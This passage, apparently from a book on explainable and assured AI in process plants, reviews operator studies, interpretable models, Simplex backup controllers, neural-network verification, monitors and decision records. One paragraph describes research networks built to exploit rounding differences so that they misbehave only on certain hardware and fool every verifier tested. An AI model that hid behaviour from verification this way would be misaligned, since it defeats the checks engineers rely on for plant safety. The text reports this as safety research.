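Much of what is known about explanations in process plants comes from EXPLAIN, a three-year project with 15 partners that ended in 2025. According to ITEA, the research programme that included EXPLAIN, there were almost no existing use cases or prototypes in these industries when the project started. The project team interviewed and observed operators, built dashboards for them, and revised the designs after each round of testing. The project's guidebook, *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, summarises the results, which are mostly about what people found useful.

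The automation firm ABB worked with the German power company LEAG to develop a dashboard that helps power-plant operators investigate anomalies. Users rated feature importance, a ranking of the signals behind an alert, as most helpful because it would help a field operator find the source of the problem. They also liked a counterfactual display that showed how a signal should have looked, which their existing systems lacked. They found links to similar past events useful too, especially when the logbook recorded how somebody had solved the problem.

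The operators wanted the AI to alert them and leave the action to them. They also preferred to open the dashboard when they needed it rather than keep it always on screen. This is reasonable in a busy control room, but it means an explanation can help only after somebody suspects a problem. If an autonomous controller makes a mistake that is not obvious, operators might never open the dashboard.

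In another test, operators of a mineral flotation process who received forecasts found sensor plots more useful than a list of available models. Participants varied in how well they understood the forecast's uncertainty band, and a display that overlaid past trends on current data confused some of them. Small design choices can therefore determine whether a correct explanation is useful.

The guidebook's most important finding for SHAP is that operators think in terms of causes, whereas feature importance often reflects correlation. In the feed composition fault, an operator who reads "compressor power: high importance" will naturally ask what is wrong with the compressor, even though the fault is in the feed. Labelling the list "signals the model used" instead of "causes" could avoid some of this confusion.

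EXPLAIN also found that designers distinguish the AI model from the explanation method, but operators often don't. A poor explanation could therefore make operators distrust a good model, or an impressive explanation could hide a bad model's faults. The guidebook recommends evaluating the two separately.

In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) tested a prototype on site with five operators, who preferred having both counterfactuals and feature importance to having either alone. This fits the results from the power plant, but five people's preferences can't show whether the combination would improve their decisions.

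Some of the tools are now in use. According to ITEA (2025), at least four of EXPLAIN's prototypes reached technology readiness level 6, meaning they have been demonstrated in realistic conditions. Viking Analytics sells a vibration monitor based on the work, and the electronics firm Prodrive uses an inspection tool internally. These companies could collect the missing evidence, such as how often maintenance staff catch a wrong alert with and without the explanation.

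### Trust among air traffic controllers

Professionals have also tested explanations in air traffic control, mostly in simulators. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from sessions in which British controllers watched two software agents direct simulated traffic. One, Hawk, follows rules; the other, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together. Neither needs an attribution method such as SHAP, because the display can show the agent's own calculations.

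The display highlighted the aircraft that had influenced each decision. This helped the controllers diagnose a mistake by Hawk, which treated a faster aircraft as a risk to a slower one ahead although the gap was closing at only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". They could find the error because the display used a concept from their own work and they could check it against the traffic in front of them.

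Falcon also displayed its full plans, which the controllers found harder to take in. One called them "a lot to interpret". More information about an agent does not necessarily make the agent easier to understand, especially when a controller has to watch many aircraft.

The explanations didn't automatically make the controllers trust the agents. The controllers trusted an agent when they thought it controlled traffic well, and they became more negative each time it repeated a mistake. Even a safe, easily understood agent could fail to win their trust if it didn't meet their professional standards. The lower trust was a good result because the controllers had found real weaknesses, but a firm that judged its explanations by trust scores alone would have counted it as a failure.

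MAHALO, a European project, compared levels of explanation more formally. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes trials in two countries with 35 working controllers, who received AI advice on keeping aircraft apart. The researchers varied how much the display showed, from a basic drawing of the advice to a more detailed diagram. They also varied whether the advice followed the individual controller's own style, the group's average or a calculated optimum. The style of the advice affected how controllers resolved conflicts and whether they accepted the advice. This complicates any test of explanations, since a controller may accept advice because it resembles what they would have done anyway.

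### Why so little evidence comes from live plants

Control-room experiments often can't isolate the effect of an explanation. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, handled alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They were in four groups with different kinds of support, including one with an AI system. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) used a simulator of the same kind of plant to compare people with no AI to people whose AI panel named the root cause of a predicted failure and the procedure to follow. Any benefit in such a comparison could come from the advice rather than the explanation. To measure the explanation's effect, researchers would have to give both groups the same advice and explain it to only one.

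Even the better-designed studies are small. The validation of ARTIMATION, another air traffic project, compared unexplained advice with a heatmap and a storyboard. It had 21 participants, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. An experiment with so few people can miss a moderate effect on accuracy and will yield very few reactions to wrong advice.

A trial in a working plant would face a further problem, because a good AI system rarely gives wrong advice. Suppose operators catch 50% of wrong recommendations without explanations, and a firm wants to know whether explanations raise this to 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong recommendations needed in each group is roughly

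7.84 × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3] / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 90

The trial therefore needs about 180 bad recommendations in total. If the system makes one a month, the trial will take 15 years. No firm will wait that long or deliberately introduce 180 bad recommendations into a live chemical process.

A training simulator avoids both problems. A firm could show 30 operators 12 planted mistakes each, with explanations for half of them, and collect 360 responses within a few weeks. The responses would not be fully independent, because each operator gives 12 of them, but the test would still be far more informative than a satisfaction survey. The mistakes would also have to be rare enough within each session that operators didn't expect them.

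Researchers should also use the simulator to test how well operators supervise an autonomous controller. The inspection and diagnosis experiments don't cover this, because people in them had to judge every case. At Yokkaichi, the controller moved the valves and the operators decided only whether to let it continue. A realistic test would let a controller run correctly for several hours, then feed it readings from a stuck thermometer without an alarm. The researchers would record how long operators took to notice, whether they stopped the controller, and how often they stopped one that was working properly.

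## Interpretable models, enforced limits and decision records

If a firm can't count on operators to catch bad decisions by reading explanations of them, it needs something else to show an auditor. It could replace the deep network with a model that people can read, or keep the network and use test results, rather than explanations, to show that it works. Either way, engineers can add safeguards that don't depend on understanding the model, and the firm can keep a record of each decision.

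### Three answers to opacity

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. She argues that a separate explanation of a black box can't be fully faithful, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make it unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its users don't know which cases those are. Even an explanation that always matches the model's output may credit inputs the model never uses, as conditional SHAP did with T2.

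Rudin calls a model interpretable if its developer has restricted its form so that people can use it, or so that it obeys known facts about the domain. The developer of the reactor's model, for example, could require that a higher temperature never lead to a smaller valve opening. One of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules based only on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs. The main objection to her proposal is that an interpretable model may make more mistakes, which can injure people in a plant or a hospital.

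Other writers, mostly on medicine, would judge a model by its results. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) prefer rigorous validation to explanation. Supporters point out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, while some treatments with convincing explanations did harm. For example, surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would stop cancer returning, until clinical trials refuted it. On this view, regulators should approve a model only for the tasks it was tested on, much as they approve a drug for particular diseases.

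A model can pass a test and still be dangerous if it is used for a decision the test didn't cover. One neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average. The forecast was right, because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care could have killed them. A plant could make the same mistake with its pumps. If the most critical pumps rarely fail because they are inspected weekly, a model will rate them as low-risk, and the failure records will confirm the rating. An engineer who could read the model would see that "critical" lowered the predicted risk and ask why.

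The plant should have tested the decision to cut inspections, not the forecast, as defenders of validation can point out. But somebody has to think of that test first, and a readable model makes it easier to do so. Validation is also harder in a plant than in medicine. A hospital can run a trial with thousands of patients, whereas a plant may have one reactor, and its operators hope never to see the most dangerous conditions.

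One compromise is to use SHAP and heat maps only for testing and diagnosis, roughly as the draft Annex 22 does. But people outside the test team sometimes need to know the reason for a decision too. A worker who asks why software gave her the night shift learns little from a report on how its developers looked for faults. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explanations more broadly against doubts about their reliability.

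Babic and colleagues, quoted by the trade site HealthExec, think the enthusiasm for explainability in healthcare is overstated. But where procedural fairness matters, they would use a readable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy. That would suit the shift roster, because a slightly less efficient roster does little harm and workers could check the rules themselves.

### The accuracy cost of readable models

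Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her best industrial evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid. The records included cable accounts dating back to the 1890s and free-text trouble tickets. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Interpretable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had been generated, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did. The most accurate models the team found were simple.

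This is a good reason to try a readable model first on maintenance records or tables of process data. It is weaker evidence about raw sensor signals. A single number from a vibration recording means nothing by itself, so somebody must first turn the recording into meaningful features before a readable model can use it. For the damaged bearing described earlier, an engineer could measure the vibration at 108 Hz and apply a simple threshold. That works if engineers already know what vibration the fault produces. When they don't, a deep network may find a pattern they would have missed.

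In control, the published comparisons suggest that readable models sacrifice more performance. Luo and colleagues' AI cooling system used roughly a tenth less energy than a rule-based controller, and the AI at Yokkaichi controlled a column that conventional control had never managed. But neither case compared the AI with the best readable controller that engineers could have built with the same data and effort. Studies of distilled decision trees come closer to that comparison. The trees usually lose some performance, though researchers have mostly tested them in games and simulations.

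*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) expresses doubt that black boxes are ever necessary for high-stakes decisions. The control results suggest that this claim is too strong for industry, but they don't show how much of the AI's advantage a well-designed readable controller could match. A firm could measure this by alternating the two controllers daily, as Luo and colleagues did.

### A simple controller that takes over at a limit

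A firm that keeps the deep network can still limit the damage the network does. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, as a design for process control. The architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a decision module that chooses between them.

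The decision module has to act before the plant reaches its limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Suppose the reactor must stay below 100 °C. The backup opens the coolant valve fully, which reduces the rate of warming by 1 °C per minute every minute. If the reactor is at T °C and warming by r °C per minute, the backup can stop it at a peak of

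T + r² / 2

At 90 °C and 4 °C per minute, the peak is 98 °C. At 90 °C and 5 °C per minute, it is 102.5 °C, so the backup would already be too late. Every minute, the system goes through four steps:

1. The AI proposes a valve opening.
2. The decision module predicts the temperature and rate of warming one minute ahead with that opening.
3. It calculates how high the temperature would peak if the backup took over at that point.
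4. If the peak is below 100 °C, the module passes the AI's setting to the valve. Otherwise the backup takes over now.

Suppose the reactor is at 86 °C and warming by 4 °C per minute, and the AI proposes an opening that wouldn't slow it. In a minute the reactor would be at 90 °C with a possible peak of 98 °C, so the module allows the opening. A minute later the AI proposes the same opening. The reactor would then reach 94 °C with a possible peak of 102 °C, so the backup takes over at 90 °C and stops the rise at 98 °C.

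As long as the assumptions hold, the reactor stays below the limit whatever the AI proposes. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller, which would greatly help a firm that retrains its networks daily. The guarantee doesn't cover steam use or product quality, and the AI can still make poor decisions while staying below the limit.

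The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the plant. If deposits in the cooling pipes mean that opening the valve reduces the rate of warming by only 0.6 °C per minute every minute, the peak from 90 °C is about 103 °C, not 98 °C. Engineers can allow for this by using the worst plausible value, but the backup would then take over more than a minute earlier, at 86 °C, and the AI would have less room to save energy. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching rule the key challenge in designing such a system.

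The decision module also needs correct readings. If it reads only T1 and T1 sticks at 80 °C, it will never call the backup. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend separate checks that each component is still sending signals and that the values are reasonable.

Engineers must also decide when the AI gets control back. Traditionally, the backup stayed in control for good after a switch, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). Newer designs hand control back once the plant is safe, but if they do so too readily, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the valve. Some also relax the requirement to verify the backup in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace this advance verification. These systems keep the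 last plan that passed the check and follow it if the backup can't produce a new one.

A system of this type already flies on F-16 fighters, with a human pilot as the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn and his aircraft went into a dive, but the system levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its developers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot said a single false manoeuvre would probably lead them to turn it off. Plant operators might react the same way to needless takeovers.

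The F-16 system also had to record data on every activation. A plant that did the same could count how often its AI relies on the backup.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) extends the pattern to controllers that contain large pretrained models. The pattern would be harder to apply to the agent that deferred the pump inspection. The backup could keep the original date, but nobody has a formula like T + r² / 2 for calculating when a deferral becomes unsafe.

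### Proving what a small network does

Formal verification proves that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tried. A common method calculates the range of possible values layer by layer. For example, if an input lies between 0 and 1, a unit that doubles it produces a value between 0 and 2.

These ranges can be too wide. If a network adds an input and then subtracts it, the result is always 0, but combining the separate ranges gives −1 to 1. The verifier then splits the input range in half and repeats the calculation, which gives −0.5 to 0.5 for each half. It keeps splitting until it proves the property, finds an input that breaks it, or runs out of time.

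The standard test case is an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers compressed a large table of instructions into 45 networks of 300 neurons each. Researchers check, for example, that the system orders a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some didn't finish. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that the contest allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 checks.

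The contest also included larger networks with industrial uses. Three of them, from Collins Aerospace, estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component and have up to 262,000 parameters. Among other things, the verifiers check whether the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 of the readings change by 5–40%. Another set predicts power grid settings, and the verifiers check that any violations of line, generator and voltage limits stay small.

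The reactor network is about a third the size of one ACAS Xu network, so it should be feasible to prove that the valve always opens to at least 60% when T1 is above 90 °C and pressure is above 6 bar. The proof would cover both readings up to stated upper limits.

But a proof about one output doesn't show that the whole system is safe. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from possible near-collisions and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid to make this manageable. When they couldn't prove the rounded system safe, they made the grid finer until they found collisions in the original system as well. These occurred even with perfect sensors, aircraft that responded to commands instantly and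 an intruder that flew straight. Similarly, to prove that the reactor stays below 100 °C, the engineer needs a model of how the reactor responds, not just a proof that the valve opens to 60%.

Verifiers also typically analyse a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ can give 0, while (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detected such differences and misbehaved only on particular hardware or software. These networks fooled every verifier tested. They were deliberate attacks, and rounding would rarely matter this much by accident, but a firm that buys a network with a proof should ask whether the proof holds for the hardware and software that will run it.

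### Monitors and the safety case

A limit or a proof may stop applying when the plant enters conditions that its engineers never considered. An envelope monitor checks for this by comparing the readings with the operating envelope. It has to check the gap between related readings as well as each reading separately. For example, if two thermometers measure the same temperature and both normally range from 75 to 95 °C, readings of 90 °C and 80 °C each look normal, but the two should never be 10 degrees apart. The monitor is guaranteed to warn only of departures that somebody specified, and a warning doesn't mean that the AI's decision was wrong.

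A confidence monitor can compare several separately trained networks, like those that Luo and colleagues used. If five networks propose openings between 69% and 71%, the AI keeps control, but if their proposals range from 45% to 95%, the backup takes over. Networks trained on the same faulty simulator can all make the same mistake, so the firm has to check on new data how often they agree on a bad answer. It also has to keep false alarms rare, because a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 14 a day for a controller that acts every minute.

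A safety case connects this evidence to a specific claim. For the claim that the AI won't take the reactor above 100 °C, it might have four supporting claims:

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The decision module calculates the peak correctly | Proof and tests of its code |
| The open valve reduces the rate of warming by at least 0.6 °C per minute every minute | Trials with fouled pipes, repeated each year |
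| The module gets the true temperature, or the monitor notices that it doesn't | Calibration records and tests of the T1–T2 check |
| The valve opens fully when the backup orders it | Monthly valve tests |

The argument fails if any of the four claims is false, and one cause can undermine several pieces of evidence. If both thermometers sit behind the same deposit in the reactor, they may both read too low by a similar amount, and the gap check will not detect the error. A reviewer should look for such shared causes, because a long document with many tests can be convincing without covering them.

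### A record of one decision

On the night when the reactor reached 90 °C, the controller opened the valve from 40% to 70%. For simplicity, suppose its networks together behave like the formula used earlier. The decision record could look like this:

| Entry | Recorded value | Auditor's question |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 September 2026, 03:12:00, plant clock | When did the controller act? |
| Raw inputs | T1 90.0 °C, T2 90.0 °C, P 6.0 bar | What readings did it receive? |
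| Versions | Model 4.2, control software 2.7, processor type | Which system made the decision? |
| Output | Ordered 70%; valve reached 70% at 03:12:04 | What did it order, and did the valve respond? |
| Confidence | Five networks proposed 69–71% | Did the networks agree? |
| Limit checks | Inside envelope; T1–T2 gap 0 °C; possible peak 94 °C, limit 100 °C | Were conditions within the tested range, and could the backup still have stopped the rise? |
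| Operator actions | Supervisor opened the trend display at 03:13 and left the AI running | Who was watching, and what did they do? |
| Replay | Same inputs: 70.0%. With T1 at 80 °C: 50%. With T2 at 80 °C: 70% | Can the firm reproduce the decision, and which readings affect it? |
| Attribution | Interventional SHAP, exact; baseline T1 and T2 80 °C, P 5 bar; T1 +20, T2 0, P +10 | How does the method divide the extra 30 points among the readings? |

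The replay is the most useful entry for finding a weakness. It shows that the controller ignores T2, so nothing would compensate if T1 got stuck. The SHAP values are consistent with this, but the auditor can reach the same conclusion without them.

A replay may not match exactly. Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could change a network's output when they ran the same input on different hardware. The firm should therefore record the processor type and decide in advance how much difference it will accept. A replay of 69.99% is harmless here, but a tiny difference near the threshold could reverse the decision of a model that accepts or rejects products.

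If the firm keeps the inputs, the model and the baseline data, an analyst can calculate the attribution later, and only for the few decisions that anyone questions. The other entries, except the replay, are lost unless the firm stores them when the decision is made, which is why EASA's objectives include recording. As with an agent's tool calls, software outside the model should write the log. If the controller sometimes explores, the log should also record whether it was exploring.

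No entry shows whether 70% was the right opening. The limit check shows that the backup could still have prevented an accident, but the same might have been true at 60% or 80%. An engineer could simulate the other openings from the recorded state, but someone who knows the process would still have to judge whether the better temperature control was worth the extra coolant.
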